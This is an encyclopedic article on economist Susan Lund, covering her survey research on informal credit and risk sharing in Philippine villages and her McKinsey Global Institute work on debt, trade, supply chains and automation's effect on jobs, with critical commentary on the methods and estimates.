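# Susan Lund: economist at the McKinsey Global Institute and the International Finance Corporation

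## Education and research on village credit in the Philippines, to 2003

Susan M. Lund is an American economist. She joined the consulting firm McKinsey and Company in the mid-1990s and became a partner and a leader of the McKinsey Global Institute (MGI), the firm's economics and business research arm. She later moved to the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the member of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies in developing countries. Most of her published work concerns debt, trade, and the effect of technology on jobs. She began her research by studying how households in four mountain villages in the Philippines used gifts and loans from one another to get through funerals, illness and lost wages.

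Lund holds a BA in economics from Northwestern University and a PhD in applied economics from Stanford, according to the World Bank's profile *Susan Lund*. Before McKinsey, she lived and worked in Africa and Asia, promoting economic development, according to State of the Net's *Susan Lund*, a speaker's profile for a 2017 conference. That profile gives 1996 as the year she joined McKinsey as a consultant, while *Worth* magazine's *Susan Lund* gives 1997. By May 2021 she was a partner, a leader of MGI and a member of IFC's Economic Advisory Board, according to Salzburg Global's *Susan Lund* of that date. By June 2022 she was IFC's Vice President for Economics and Private Sector Development. IFC's organization chart of 16 September 2025 lists that post as vacant.

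Lund's unpublished dissertation at Stanford's Food Research Institute, *Informal Credit and Risk-Sharing Networks in the Rural Philippines*, is dated June 1996. The development economist Marcel Fafchamps taught at the institute from 1989 until it closed in the summer of 1996, according to his website, *Marcel Fafchamps*. He and Lund ran a village survey and wrote a paper from it, finishing the first version in April 1997 and revising it until April 2000. In the revised version, *Risk-Sharing Networks in Rural Philippines*, Fafchamps and Lund (2000) refer readers to the dissertation for details of the data. The *Journal of Development Economics* published the final article, *Risk-sharing networks in rural Philippines* (Fafchamps and Lund, 2003), when Lund had been at McKinsey for several years. By April 2026, the bibliographic database EconPapers listed 644 citations to it.

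### The survey

By the mid-1990s economists had good evidence that consumption in poor villages varies much less than income. Since villagers had no formal insurance, households had to be helping one another informally through losses of income or sudden expenses, which economists call risk sharing. Economists could not tell from consumption data how households did this, and Fafchamps and Lund tried to find out.

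They took a census of households in selected districts of the Cordillera mountains, in the northern Philippines, and drew a random sample of 206 from four villages. Interviewers could reach most of the households only on foot. They visited each one three times, three months apart, from July 1994, just after the rice harvest, to March 1995. Nearly every household farmed, but few lived off it, and non-farm earnings averaged 15,178 pesos per household over the nine months, compared with 5,596 pesos' worth of rice.

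At the start of the study, each household named the people it could rely on in need, or who relied on it. The average list had 4.6 names, mostly close family. Asking first was important because if the researchers had later defined a network as whoever had lent the household money, they would have picked out people who happened to have money to spare, and the definition itself would have created a "network effect".

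In each round the household then listed its gifts and loans, including meals and days of labour, along with illnesses, funerals and lost jobs. It also rated its own financial situation, and that of each person in its network, from −2 (very good) to +2 (very bad). Some of those people were in the sample themselves, so the researchers could compare their ratings of themselves with the ratings others gave them. The correlation was 0.29, which suggests villagers had only a rough idea of how their friends and relatives were doing.

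### Testing whether the village is the insurer

If a village shares risk perfectly, its households in effect pool their income. Each household's consumption then depends on the size of the pool and its established share. Bad luck, such as a failed crop, should lower a household's consumption only by slightly reducing the village total.

Consumption equals income plus net gifts, plus net borrowing, plus whatever the household draws from its assets. So under perfect sharing a loss of income has to come back, peso for peso, through gifts, loans or assets. This lets the researchers test a theory about consumption with records of gifts and loans. In slightly simplified notation, their regression for each household in each round is:

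*g + b = α₀ + α₁z + α₂Z + α₃X + α₄X′ + α₅V + ε*

*g* is net gifts received, and *b* is net informal borrowing, with repayments counted in both directions. *z* is the household's own shock, and *Z* is the sum of the shocks to the people it named. *X* and *X′* are characteristics of the household and of its network, such as age and skills. *V* is a separate term for each village in each round, which absorbs anything that affected the whole village at once, and *ε* is the unexplained remainder.

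α₁ is positive if gifts and loans help at all, and equals the size of the loss if they cover it in full. α₂ is more informative because it shows whether households share risk with the whole village or only with family and friends. If the whole village is the pool, α₂ should be zero, because a brother's misfortune matters only as part of the village total, which *V* already controls for. If the pool is family and friends, α₂ should be negative, because a brother in trouble has less to give.

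Suppose a household gets a medical bill of 4,000 pesos. If all 100 households in its village pool everything, each pays 40 pesos, and the household receives 3,960 from the others. If it pools only with three friends, each of the four pays 1,000, and it receives 3,000. If one of those friends then gets an identical bill, the four must cover 8,000 pesos, or 2,000 each, and the first household receives 2,000, which is 1,000 less than before. In the pooled village, a second bill costs every household another 40 pesos, whether it falls on a friend or a stranger. The term α₂ is meant to detect the 1,000-peso drop in the group of friends.

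Fafchamps and Lund acknowledged that small circles could still provide village-wide insurance if they overlapped, because money could pass from one to the next until it reached everyone. Ambrus, Mobius and Szeidl later modelled this in *Consumption Risk-Sharing in Social Networks*. In their model, the amount of insurance depends on how many links a group has with the rest of the community relative to the group's size, and networks with links in several directions can share risk very well. A negative α₂ is therefore evidence that friction in these villages keeps money from reaching everyone it would reach under perfect sharing.

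### What the villagers' gifts and loans covered

A comparison of averages is evidence against village-wide insurance. Households that had a severe illness, a funeral, or a head or spouse out of work received 1,556 pesos in net gifts in that round, compared with 706 for the rest, and borrowed 1,127 pesos, compared with 547. Households with trouble elsewhere in their network had net borrowing of minus 310 pesos, meaning that they lent or repaid more than they borrowed. Households whose networks had no trouble borrowed 1,076 pesos.

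The regressions put this in terms of one step on the five-point scale (in pesos per round):

| | Net gifts | Net informal borrowing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own shock, simple regression | 275 | 605 | 880 |
| Network shock, simple regression | −412 | −234 | −646 |
| Own shock, stricter regression | 2,724 | 1,162 | 3,886 |
| Network shock, stricter regression | −171 | −1,307 | −1,478 |

Old people fall ill more often and also get more support from their children, whether or not they are ill. In the stricter version, the researchers therefore added household fixed effects, which compare each household with itself in other rounds. They also replaced each household's rating of its own misfortune with one predicted from recorded events such as illnesses and funerals, because a household that raised money easily may rate its misfortune as milder.

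All the effects have the same sign in both versions, but their sizes are less consistent. The effect of a household's own shock on gifts is ten times larger in the stricter version. Fafchamps and Lund attribute this to measurement error in the ratings, which is plausible for a five-point scale. But the stricter estimates are also much noisier. Among them, only the effect of a household's own shock on gifts and loans together is significant at the usual 5% level. The network effect on the total, which was strong in the simple regression, is significant only at the 10% level.

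Loans fell more than gifts when the network was in trouble, even though about 70% of informal loans came from people the household had not named. The researchers thought this happened because named relatives in trouble borrowed from the same wider circle of cousins and neighbours, who then had less to lend. Their conversations with villagers supported this explanation.

They then set the extra help that followed each kind of shock against what such a shock had cost on average in a preliminary survey a year earlier, again in pesos:

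| Shock | Average cost | Extra gifts | Extra loans | Total help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funeral or similar ritual | 5,268 | 3,925 | 1,043 | 4,968 |
| Head or spouse out of work | 1,235 | 409 | 971 | 1,380 |
| Acute illness | 1,905 | −583 | 217 | −367 |
| Mild illness | 402 | −815 | −461 | −1,277 |
| Other member out of work | 1,848 | −542 | −682 | −1,224 |

Households received help close to the full cost of funerals and of unemployment of the head or spouse, but none for illness. Funerals cost about a third of a household's average non-farm earnings for the nine months. One possible reason for the difference is that neighbours can verify a funeral more easily than an illness; Fafchamps and Lund had expected easily observed shocks to be better covered. That explanation is hard to rely on, however, because mild illness appears to reduce help by three times its cost, and they wrote that the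 health estimates "do not make much sense".

The funeral estimate has a standard error of 2,086 pesos, so half cover would fit the data about as well as full cover. For acute illness, the published test rejects full cover with a t-statistic of 13.7, but its formula uses the coefficient's standard error where it should use a standard deviation, which inflates the result. Dividing the gap of 2,272 pesos by its combined standard error gives about 2.4. Full cover for acute illness still looks unlikely, but less so than the published test suggests.

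Households had few other ways to cope. In the simple regression, a bad shock changed livestock sales by 6 pesos and crop sales by 20, neither distinguishable from zero, and it did not lead people to earn more elsewhere. Most households kept only a few pigs and some fowl, in steep, humid country that is bad for raising animals. Savings fell after a shock, although the survey recorded only whether they had gone up or down. In the stricter regression, this result was just short of significance even at the 10% level.

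### Loans without interest

Loans from friends and relatives made up about 70% of new borrowing by value. None had a written contract, 1% required collateral, and nearly 80% carried no interest. Borrowers repaid less than was due on 18% of the informal loans repaid during the survey, yet a lender complained of default only once. In a tenth of cases, the borrower repaid more than was due. Over half the households had at some time both lent to and borrowed from the same partner. Following earlier researchers, Fafchamps and Lund call this quasi-credit, meaning flexible, zero-interest loans between people who know each other, which serve partly as insurance.

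Quasi-credit makes sense when help is voluntary and people expect to need help in return. A household gives today only if the cost is no greater than the value it puts on being able to call on others later. A loan lowers that cost because it entitles the giver to ask for the money, whereas a gift leaves the return favour vague. Lower costs make more help possible. If villagers helped one another purely out of affection, they could give gifts without keeping track of who owed what. In an ordinary credit market, lenders would charge interest, and more of it in bad times. Fafchamps worked out this theory in *Risk Sharing and Quasi-Credit*, which places loans between friends half-way between market exchange and gift.

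The evidence for reciprocity is stronger than the evidence for a sharp distinction between loans and gifts. Households borrowed about 23 pesos less for every 100 pesos of informal debt they already owed. But villagers seem to have kept some account of gifts too, since every 100 pesos of gifts in one round was associated with about 44 fewer pesos of gifts in the next, though this estimate is less certain. Affection may also have been a motive, since most of the gifts and loans passed between relatives, but it does not explain the loans well on its own.

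*Risk Sharing Networks in Rural Philippines*, a 1997 working paper, states in its abstract that households share risk through zero-interest loans "rather than gifts". In the abstract of the 2000 version, the loans are "combined with pure transfers", though the introduction keeps the old phrase. The newer wording fits the results better, because in the stricter regression a household's own shock raises gifts 2.3 times as much as loans. The 2000 abstract also adds the finding about livestock and grain, and softens a flat denial of village-level insurance to "does not appear to take place".

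### Later work with the same data

Lund passed on the survey data, which Fafchamps reused with the economist Flore Gubert. The original paper had not settled why people had the networks they had. Its estimates could be misleading if households picked partners whose luck tended to be the opposite of their own, so Fafchamps and Lund had checked for this by assigning each household five random "partners" a thousand times. On average, the random partners' shocks were uncorrelated with the household's own, while real partners' shocks had a correlation of 0.22, so people had evidently not chosen their networks to spread risk.

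Fafchamps and Gubert (2005) reached a similar view in *The Formation of Risk Sharing Networks* by modelling which pairs of households had links. Living close together was a major predictor. They found little sign that people formed ties to pool income risk, but some sign that they did so for health risk, which does not fit well with the earlier finding that illness drew no help. They counted 189 network members who belonged to surveyed households, while the 2000 paper has 283, so the two papers must have matched names differently.

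Their second paper revised the account of how the loans worked as insurance. The 2000 version had stressed that lenders forgave part of a debt when the borrower was in difficulty. In *Contingent Loan Repayment in the Philippines*, Fafchamps and Gubert (2007) found that lenders rarely reduced the principal. Borrowers planned to repay less than they had received on only 6.3% of loans, including formal ones. Lenders instead gave borrowers more time to repay. Even on loans with interest, a late borrower owed no extra interest for the delay, so the debt did not grow while a family recovered from a bad season.

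## McKinsey research on debt, finance and trade, 1996 to 2020

Lund spent about 25 years at McKinsey. She began as a consultant to private companies and later moved into research at MGI, according to State of the Net. She was at MGI by 2006, when it published *Putting China's Capital to Work*, which she wrote with Diana Farrell, then the institute's director, and others. She was director of research by about 2010, according to a profile in the journal *World Economics*, and "Partner and Director of Research" by about 2013, according to *Worth*. She was later a partner and a leader of MGI, according to profiles such as one from about 2016 on the economics site VoxEU. In 2020 she also helped lead McKinsey's team modelling the effect of Covid-19 on economic growth, according to the Brussels think tank Bruegel.

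Two profiles from her time at IFC, the World Economic Forum's *Remote working is here to stay. But who will be doing it?* and the Milken Institute's *Susan Marie Lund*, say she spent "over 20 years as a partner". That would mean she became a partner by about 2002, within six years of starting as a consultant, but the profile from about 2010 does not call her one. The two texts are nearly identical, so they probably share a source and count as one piece of evidence. The World Bank profile says only that she was a partner. The evidence supports her having worked at McKinsey for more than 20 years and having become a partner by about 2013.

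The phrase "leader of MGI" could also mislead, because Lund led project teams but did not run the institute. In August 2020, she was one of eight partners below the three senior partners who ran it, co-chairs James Manyika and Sven Smit and director Jonathan Woetzel.

### How MGI produces its reports

McKinsey's partners fund MGI, and no client or government commissions its reports. A council of McKinsey leaders helps choose the topics. An MGI partner leads each project with a small team, mostly consultants on loan from McKinsey's offices, and draws on the firm's industry specialists and proprietary data.

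McKinsey Global Institute's *Risk, resilience, and rebalancing in global value chains* (2020) has eleven authors, with Lund listed first. Five, including Lund, held posts at MGI. Another five came from the parts of McKinsey that advise clients, among them the head of its supply chain practice. The eleventh, Kyle Hutzler, ran a project team of seven more people, and the preface includes thanks to dozens of other colleagues.

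The report states that it is independent and "not intended to promote the interests of McKinsey's clients". But McKinsey sells advice on supply chains, so it had an interest in the report's recommendation that companies invest in making theirs more resilient. This is a reason to look closely at how the team estimated the cost of disruptions, though it does not make the findings wrong.

Outside academics advise on the reports but do not referee them as they would a journal article. The adviser on the 2020 report was Laura Tyson, a Berkeley economist who had chaired President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers. She also wrote newspaper commentaries with Lund, including at least two for Project Syndicate, so she was as much Lund's collaborator as an outside adviser.

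Lund's main co-authors on debt and trade were all directors of MGI:

| Co-author | Base | Reports on debt and trade with Lund |
|---|---|---|
| James Manyika | San Francisco | *Debt and deleveraging* (2010), *Digital globalization* (2016), *Globalization in transition* (2019), *Risk, resilience, and rebalancing* (2020) |
| Jonathan Woetzel | Shanghai | *Debt and (not much) deleveraging* (2015), and the same reports as Manyika from 2016 on |
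| Jacques Bughin | Brussels | *Digital globalization*, *Globalization in transition* |
| Richard Dobbs | London | *Debt and deleveraging*, *Debt and (not much) deleveraging* |
| Charles Roxburgh | London | *Debt and deleveraging*, *Mapping global capital markets 2011* |

Manyika, Woetzel and Bughin also worked with her on jobs and automation. Manyika left for Google in 2022 to become senior vice president for technology and society, and later also took charge of Google Research. Roxburgh moved to the British Treasury in 2013.

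These reports have so many authors that it is rarely possible to say who had a particular idea, though the order of names helps a little. Roxburgh comes first on the 2010 debt report, but Lund comes first on the journal version, which only she and Roxburgh signed. Roxburgh also presented the debt work, for example at Bruegel in January 2013. Lund comes first on the trade reports of 2019 and 2020, and the preface to the 2020 report lists her first among those who led the research. It is fair to credit her with leading the two trade studies and with a large share of the debt work, but not with any single estimate in them.

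### Debt and deleveraging

MGI began an annual series on the world's capital markets in 2003, and by about 2010 Lund was leading the research. The series drew on databases of financial assets, cross-border capital flows and foreign investments covering more than 100 countries since 1990, according to McKinsey Global Institute's *Long Term Trends in the Global Capital Markets*. Its main measure was the global financial stock, which adds the market value of shares to outstanding bonds and loans. beSpacific's *Mapping global capital markets 2011* (2011), a summary of that year's survey, reports that the stock grew from $175 trillion in 2008 to $212 trillion at the end of 2010, passing its 2007 peak.

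That total is a poor measure of how indebted the world is, because it rises whenever share prices recover, even if nobody borrows more. For the debt studies, the researchers left out shares and sorted loans and bonds by who owed them: households, non-financial companies, governments, or banks and other financial institutions. They divided each sector's debt by GDP.

*Debt and deleveraging* did this for ten mature economies and four emerging ones. At the end of 2008, total debt was 469% of GDP in Britain, 459% in Japan, 290% in the United States and 158% in China. National totals hid large differences in who had borrowed, and the paper used a "heat map" to rate each sector of each economy by how likely it was to cut its debt. Households and commercial property in the United States, Britain and Spain were among the most likely.

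In the journal version of *Debt and Deleveraging*, Lund and Roxburgh (2010) analysed 45 episodes since 1930 in which countries had reduced their ratio of debt to GDP, concentrating on the 32 that followed a financial crisis. In about half of these, borrowers cut their spending, so that debt grew more slowly than output or fell. In most of the others, high inflation or mass default reduced the ratio. Economies rarely reduced it through growth alone. The typical episode began about two years after the crisis, lasted six or seven years, and cut the ratio by about a quarter. Output usually shrank in the first few years and then recovered.

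The ratio of debt to GDP can fall this much without any net repayment. Suppose a country owes 300% of its GDP and its total debt stays fixed while GDP, including inflation, grows by 5% a year. After six years, GDP is 34% larger and the ratio has fallen by a quarter, to 224%. But if GDP shrinks at first, the ratio can rise even while people are paying off their loans, which is one reason deleveraging takes so long.

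The 2010 report went further and said that a long period of deleveraging nearly always follows a major financial crisis. The 45 episodes cannot show this, because the researchers chose them for having a fall in debt. The episodes can show how long a reduction takes once it happens, but not how often crises lead to one. Finding that out would have required a list of crises, including those after which debt kept growing.

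Five years later, Lund and her colleagues found that the world as a whole had not deleveraged. *Debt and (not much) deleveraging* covered 47 countries and gave these totals (in trillions of dollars at constant exchange rates):

| Sector | End of 2007 | Mid-2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Households | 33 | 40 |
| Non-financial companies | 38 | 56 |
| Governments | 33 | 58 |
| Financial institutions | 37 | 45 |
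| Total | 142 | 199 |
| Total as a share of GDP | 269% | 286% |

The $57 trillion increase drew the most attention. Bruegel's *The global debt overhang* (2015) opened its survey of the subject with that figure and the finding that every major economy had more debt relative to GDP than in 2007.

The heat map was more accurate than the general claim. Households in the United States, Britain and Spain did reduce their debts relative to income. But governments borrowed heavily to support their economies through the recession, and their debt accounts for $25 trillion of the increase. China accounts for another large part, which partly overlaps with the government figure. Its total debt quadrupled in seven years, from $7 trillion to $28 trillion. The 2015 report warned that nearly half of China's lending outside the financial sector depended on property. The long property slump that began there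 in 2021 confirmed the worry about developers, although no general banking crisis followed.

A more basic objection is that adding up gross debts exaggerates the burden. Every debt is also someone's asset, so the world's net debt is zero. The totals also count some borrowing twice. If a bank sells a bond for $1 million and lends the money to home buyers, the table shows $1 million of financial debt and $1 million of household debt, although only $1 million of savings has gone into houses. Leaving out financial institutions' debt would lower the mid-2014 ratio from 286% to about 221%.

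Splitting debt by sector answers part of this well. When house prices fall, indebted households have to cut their spending, and their creditors do not spend enough extra to make up for it. Gross debt in one sector can therefore be a warning sign of recession even if the country's net debt is zero. But the headline total is still a poor measure of risk, because $57 trillion of extra debt could be dangerous or harmless depending on who owes it and what they bought with it.

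Global debt is now higher in dollars, but its ratio to GDP has changed less. The International Monetary Fund (2025) put global debt, excluding that of financial institutions, at $251 trillion in 2024, or just above 235% of GDP.

### Data flows and the value of globalization

The capital-market surveys had recorded a collapse in cross-border finance after 2008, and trade in goods was growing more slowly too. Lund and her colleagues argued that globalization was changing form, as more services and data crossed borders.

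*Digital globalization* tried to estimate the value of this. International internet bandwidth in use had grown 45-fold since 2005. MGI's researchers estimated how countries' GDP had varied with their flows of goods, services, finance, people and data, using bandwidth to measure data flows. They compared the actual world with a hypothetical one without such flows. MGI researchers summarised the result in the Bretton Woods Committee's *Digital Protectionism and Barriers to International Data Flows*: flows of all kinds had raised world GDP by at least 10%, or $7.8 trillion in 2014 alone. Data accounted for $2.8 trillion of this, more than trade in goods.

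The estimate for data is the weakest in this line of work. Bandwidth measures the volume of data, which has little to do with its value. A film uses far more bandwidth than an instruction to pay a supplier a million dollars. Countries also buy more bandwidth as they get richer, so rising income probably explains some of the correlation between bandwidth and GDP. And because many data flows help arrange trade in goods or deliver services, it is hard to separate the contribution of the data from that of the trade.

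Official trade statistics largely miss free services such as email, maps and video calls, and bandwidth is one of the few measures available for many countries. That is a good reason to make a rough estimate, but the estimate is not precise enough to rank data above goods.

The article for the Bretton Woods Committee, a group that supports international economic cooperation, also used the $2.8 trillion estimate to argue against barriers to data flows. But the estimate compares existing flows with none at all. It gives little idea of what a country would lose from a narrower rule, such as one requiring banks to keep customer records at home, because companies might comply cheaply by renting local servers. As evidence on small businesses, the article cites eBay's finding that between 88% and 100% of sellers on its platform in 18 countries were exporters, but businesses that choose to sell on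 an international website are not typical.

### Is trade retreating or changing?

*Globalization in transition* used firmer data, covering 1995 to 2017 and 43 countries that accounted for 96% of world trade. It examined 23 global value chains, meaning the stages of making a product or service spread over several countries. Its main measure was trade intensity, the share of output sold across borders. In value chains that produce goods, this fell from 28.1% in 2007 to 22.5% in 2017.

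Trade had grown over the decade, but output had grown faster, and countries, above all China, were using more of their output at home. Chinese factories exported 17% of what they made in 2007 but only 9% in 2017, as Chinese consumers grew richer and Chinese companies learned to make parts they had once imported. Because China was becoming a much larger share of world output, this shift pulled down the global average.

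The report also disputed the common view that companies trade mainly to take advantage of cheap labour. The researchers counted trade as driven by cheap labour if goods went from a low-wage country to one at least five times richer per person, and only 18% of goods trade met that test. The test is crude, since lower wages may help a Polish car plant win German customers even though Germany is not five times richer than Poland. But the share had also been falling in many labour-intensive industries, which is stronger evidence against the common view. Simon London, who hosted a McKinsey podcast with Lund about the report, described trade as the result of sourcing decisions by millions of companies, and said these forces were bigger than any one government's trade policy.

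Trade in services was growing about 60% faster than trade in goods but was still much smaller in official figures, at $5.1 trillion in 2017 compared with $17.3 trillion. MGI's researchers argued that trade in services was already larger if it included the design, software and other services embodied in exported goods, the intangible assets that companies send to their foreign subsidiaries, and free digital services. The first adjustment is standard in research on value chains. The other two require putting prices on things that nobody sells, so the claim that services had overtaken goods is much less certain than the claim that they were growing faster.

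Wladawsky-Berger (2019) compared the report with a gloomier article that tracked a dozen measures of global integration, seven of which had declined since 2008. Cross-border investment had fallen from 3.5% of world GDP in 2007 to 1.3% in 2018, and cross-border bank loans from 60% in 2006 to about 36%. International parcels and flights were growing fast, and data had grown 64-fold. The two accounts are consistent on most of the facts but differ on whether more data and services make up for less investment and lending, and there is no common unit for comparing them. "Transition" describes trade fairly, but much of cross-border finance had shrunk.

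### The cost of disruption

The 2020 report examined how often events such as earthquakes, cyberattacks and pandemics interrupt production, and what they cost. MGI's researchers began with the concern that long supply chains had become efficient but fragile. They found 180 products, worth $134 billion in trade in 2018, for which a single country supplied the vast majority of exports. Makers of communication equipment, computers and semiconductors were among the most exposed to shocks, because they trade heavily and depend on a few countries. Food and drink companies were among the least exposed.

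Averaged across industries, a company could expect a disruption of a month or longer every 3.7 years, and one of more than two months every 4.9 years. The researchers combined such frequencies with the financial accounts of 325 companies in 13 industries. In their model, the average company loses 42% of one year's earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization (EBITDA) in each decade, or about 4% a year if spread evenly. Lund (2021) put the loss per decade at 45% when she presented the findings to the National Academy of Sciences in *Risk, resilience, and rebalancing in global value chains*.

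The report also says that a 100-day disruption happens every five to seven years and could erase almost a year's earnings in some industries. This is hard to reconcile with an average loss of 42% of a year's earnings per decade. A company would have between 1.4 and 2 such disruptions in a decade, so each could cost it at most 21% to 29% of a year's earnings, even if it lost nothing from anything else. But a company earns about 27% of its annual income in 100 ordinary days, and it still has to pay many of its costs when the factory is idle. So either most 100-day disruptions stop only part of a company's production, or the average is too low. In either case, a loss of almost a year's earnings must be far from typical.

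The researchers also estimated that 16% to 26% of global goods exports, worth $2.9 trillion to $4.6 trillion a year, could move to new countries within five years. They based this range on which industries had economic reasons to move and which ones governments might want at home for security or self-sufficiency. Clothing and furniture production might move for economic reasons, and medicine production for political ones. The researchers thought moving would be too expensive for many other industries, because companies depended on specialised suppliers they had worked with for years. For these industries, they recommended cheaper precautions, such as holding more stock, arranging second suppliers and designing products with fewer special parts.

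The range is an estimate of what could move, so a smaller shift by 2025 would not refute it. It is also broad enough to fit both a modest adjustment and a major reorganisation of world trade. Total trade kept growing over the period it covered, despite war in Ukraine and steep American tariffs. In December 2025 the UN trade agency UNCTAD projected that trade in goods and services would exceed $35 trillion that year for the first time, with services again growing faster than goods.

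## Research on jobs and automation, 2011 to 2021

Lund's first reports on jobs appeared during the slow recovery from the 2008 financial crisis, when the main worry was a general shortage of work. In *An economy that works* (2011), she, Manyika and colleagues calculated that the United States needed 21 million new jobs by 2020 to return to full employment, which they expected only in their most optimistic scenario. In fact, unemployment fell to 5% by late 2015 and 3.5% by the end of 2019. *The world at work* (2012) projected that by 2020 employers worldwide would be short of about 40 million college-educated workers, while at least 90 million workers with little schooling would be surplus. *Game changers* (2013), with Lund as first author, proposed five ways to raise American growth, including shale gas and better training.

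*Independent work* (2016) used a survey of about 8,000 people in the United States and five European countries. Lund and her colleagues estimated that 20% to 30% of working-age people did some freelance, self-employed or similar work, and that more than half of them did it to supplement other income. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found in 2017 that only 6.9% of American workers were independent contractors. Much of the gap exists because the Bureau asked about people's main job in a single week, while MGI also counted anyone who had earned a little on the side during the year.

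### How much work could machines do?

Lund wrote her best-known study of automation, *Jobs lost, jobs gained*, with Manyika and six others, and MGI published it at the end of 2017. The study covers 46 countries that produce almost 90% of world output, with more detail on the United States, Germany, Japan, China, Mexico and India.

Its starting point was *A future that works*, an MGI report from January 2017 that Lund did not co-write. That report divided about 800 occupations into some 2,000 activities. A shop assistant, for example, greets customers, answers questions about products, takes payments and tidies the shelves. For each activity, the report assessed the level of performance needed in 18 capabilities, such as recognising patterns, handling small objects and sensing emotions, and whether existing technology could reach that level. The technical automation potential is the share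 of working time spent on activities for which it could, which was about half. Fewer than 5% of occupations consisted entirely of such activities.

Assessing each activity separately is much better than asking whether a machine could replace a shop assistant, because a machine that takes payments may be useless at calming an angry customer. But the method depends on experts judging each capability correctly, and on activities being separable. A nurse who takes a patient's temperature also checks whether the patient looks worse than yesterday, so a sensor that only takes the temperature has not automated the visit. The activity data also describe American jobs. Lewandowski and colleagues (2022) found that workers in poorer countries do more routine work than people with the same job title in rich ones, so an American list of activities is a rough guide to what a clerk does in India.

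Critics often object that feasible automation may never happen. *Jobs lost, jobs gained* does deal with this, by modelling adoption separately. Companies first have to turn a laboratory technique into a product. The product then has to cost less than the local wage for the same work, so the model has automation arriving earlier in Germany than in India. After that, adoption follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first and then faster, based on past technologies that took between 8 and 28 years to spread almost fully. Varying these assumptions gave the following range for 2030:

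| Pace of adoption | Share of working hours automated | Workers displaced | Workers who must change occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest | Close to zero | About 10 million | Very few |
| Midpoint | 15% | 400 million | 75 million |
| Fastest | 30% | 800 million | 375 million |

The midpoint was 26% of hours in Japan, 24% in Germany and 23% in the United States, but only 16% in China, 13% in Mexico and 9% in India.

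A range from almost nothing to 800 million people reflects the uncertainty, but it is so wide that hardly any outcome could prove the model wrong. Most of the publicity was about the top of the range, which made matters worse. The BBC's headline was that robots would take 800 million jobs by 2030.

### From working hours to workers

The researchers converted hours into workers by multiplying the 46 countries' workforce, about 2.67 billion, by 15%, which gives 400 million. They did not identify particular workers whose jobs would disappear. If software saves each of 100 clerks 15% of the week, this method gives 15 displaced workers, though the employer might keep all 100 and give them other work. The economist James Bessen has pointed out that American banks installed hundreds of thousands of cash machines without reducing the number of tellers for decades, because branches became cheaper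 to run and banks opened more. Teller numbers fell sharply later, as customers moved to online banking, so saved hours can lead to lost jobs after a long delay.

Only some displaced workers need an occupational transition, which is why the last two columns of the table differ so much. Suppose automation removes 25 office clerks' jobs and 10 care jobs, while rising demand adds 10 clerks' jobs and 25 care jobs. Automation has displaced 35 people, but 10 of the clerks and all 10 care workers can find the same kind of work again. The other 15 clerks have to change occupation, and the 15 remaining care jobs are open to them.

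If automation happens twice as fast and demand stays the same, it displaces 70 people, and 40 clerks have to leave clerical work. There are only 5 spare care jobs, so the economy is 35 jobs short. New demand absorbs many of the initial job losses but few of the additional ones, which is roughly why doubling the number of people displaced from 400 million to 800 million multiplies the number who must change occupations by five.

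Automation's effect on unemployment depends on how long displaced workers take to find new jobs. In the midpoint scenario, automation displaces about 39 million workers in the United States by 2030, or 2.8 million a year over 14 years. American employers already lay off or dismiss about 20 million people in a normal year. If each of the 2.8 million takes six months to find work, 1.4 million more people are unemployed at any one time, or about 0.8% of the workforce, which could be barely noticeable. If each takes two years, the figure is 5.6 million, or 3.4%, which could be as bad as a serious recession.

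Even this leaves out lower pay in the new job. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993) found that long-serving workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs in Pennsylvania were still earning about 25% less several years later.

### Where the new jobs come from

Lund and her colleagues also estimated how many jobs several economic trends would create. Rising incomes would create the most, 250 million to 280 million, as consumers in developing countries bought more of almost everything. Ageing populations would require 50 million to 85 million more workers in health care and related fields, and developing and running new technology would require 20 million to 50 million. Construction, cleaner energy and paid care for children and old people would add more, particularly if governments chose to spend on them. The total was 555 million to 890 million jobs, and the higher figure depended on that extra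 spending.

At the midpoint pace of automation, even 555 million new jobs would replace the 400 million lost and leave 155 million for a growing workforce. At the fastest pace, 800 million workers would be looking for those 555 million jobs. The conclusion that there will be enough work therefore holds for moderate automation, but it holds for fast automation only if countries also invest much more.

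I think the deeper problem, though, is that the model assumes most of the job creation.

 

The projection of new jobs assumes income growth taken from outside economic forecasts. But incomes will grow that fast only if displaced workers find new jobs and have wages to spend. If the gains from automation go mainly to shareholders, who spend less of each extra dollar, demand could fall short. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, found that American districts that took on more industrial robots between 1990 and 2007 ended up with lower employment and wages than others, so new jobs do not automatically make up for lost ones, at least locally.

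Lund and her colleagues reasonably replied that they had left out jobs that do not exist yet. Based on past experience, they expected 8% to 9% of labor demand in 2030 to be in new kinds of occupation. Autor and colleagues (2024) support them in *New Frontiers*, which found that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. History gives good grounds for expecting new work, but little evidence about whether it will arrive by 2030 or suit the people who need it.

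### Why other estimates differ

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. They asked machine-learning researchers to judge whether 70 occupations could be automated, then used a statistical model to extend those judgments to 702. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), working for the OECD, used survey data on individual workers' tasks and estimated 9% across 21 countries. Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018), also for the OECD, estimated 14% across 32.

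Much of the disagreement is about what to count. If ten bookkeepers each spend half their time on work that software could do, MGI's method counts five workers' worth of hours. A study of whole occupations may count all ten as at risk, while a study of individual jobs may count none, because each bookkeeper still has other work to do. Frey and Osborne later stressed that their 47% figure described what technology might make possible and was not a prediction of how many jobs would be lost.

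In *Rage against the machine?*, Tyson and Lund (2017) cited Frey and Osborne together with MGI as finding that technology could automate large shares of employment, although MGI had measured shares of working time.

### Skills, places and the pandemic

In *Skill shift* (2018), Lund and her co-authors examined how people would spend the working hours that remained after automation. They sorted work in the United States and five European countries into 25 skills and projected the hours spent on each from 2016 to 2030. Hours using technological skills would rise by 55%, and those using social and emotional skills by 24%. Physical and manual work would fall by 14%, and work using basic literacy, numeracy and data entry by 15%. They also surveyed more than 3,000 business leaders, but the projections use the same automation model as the earlier research, so they do not test it independently.

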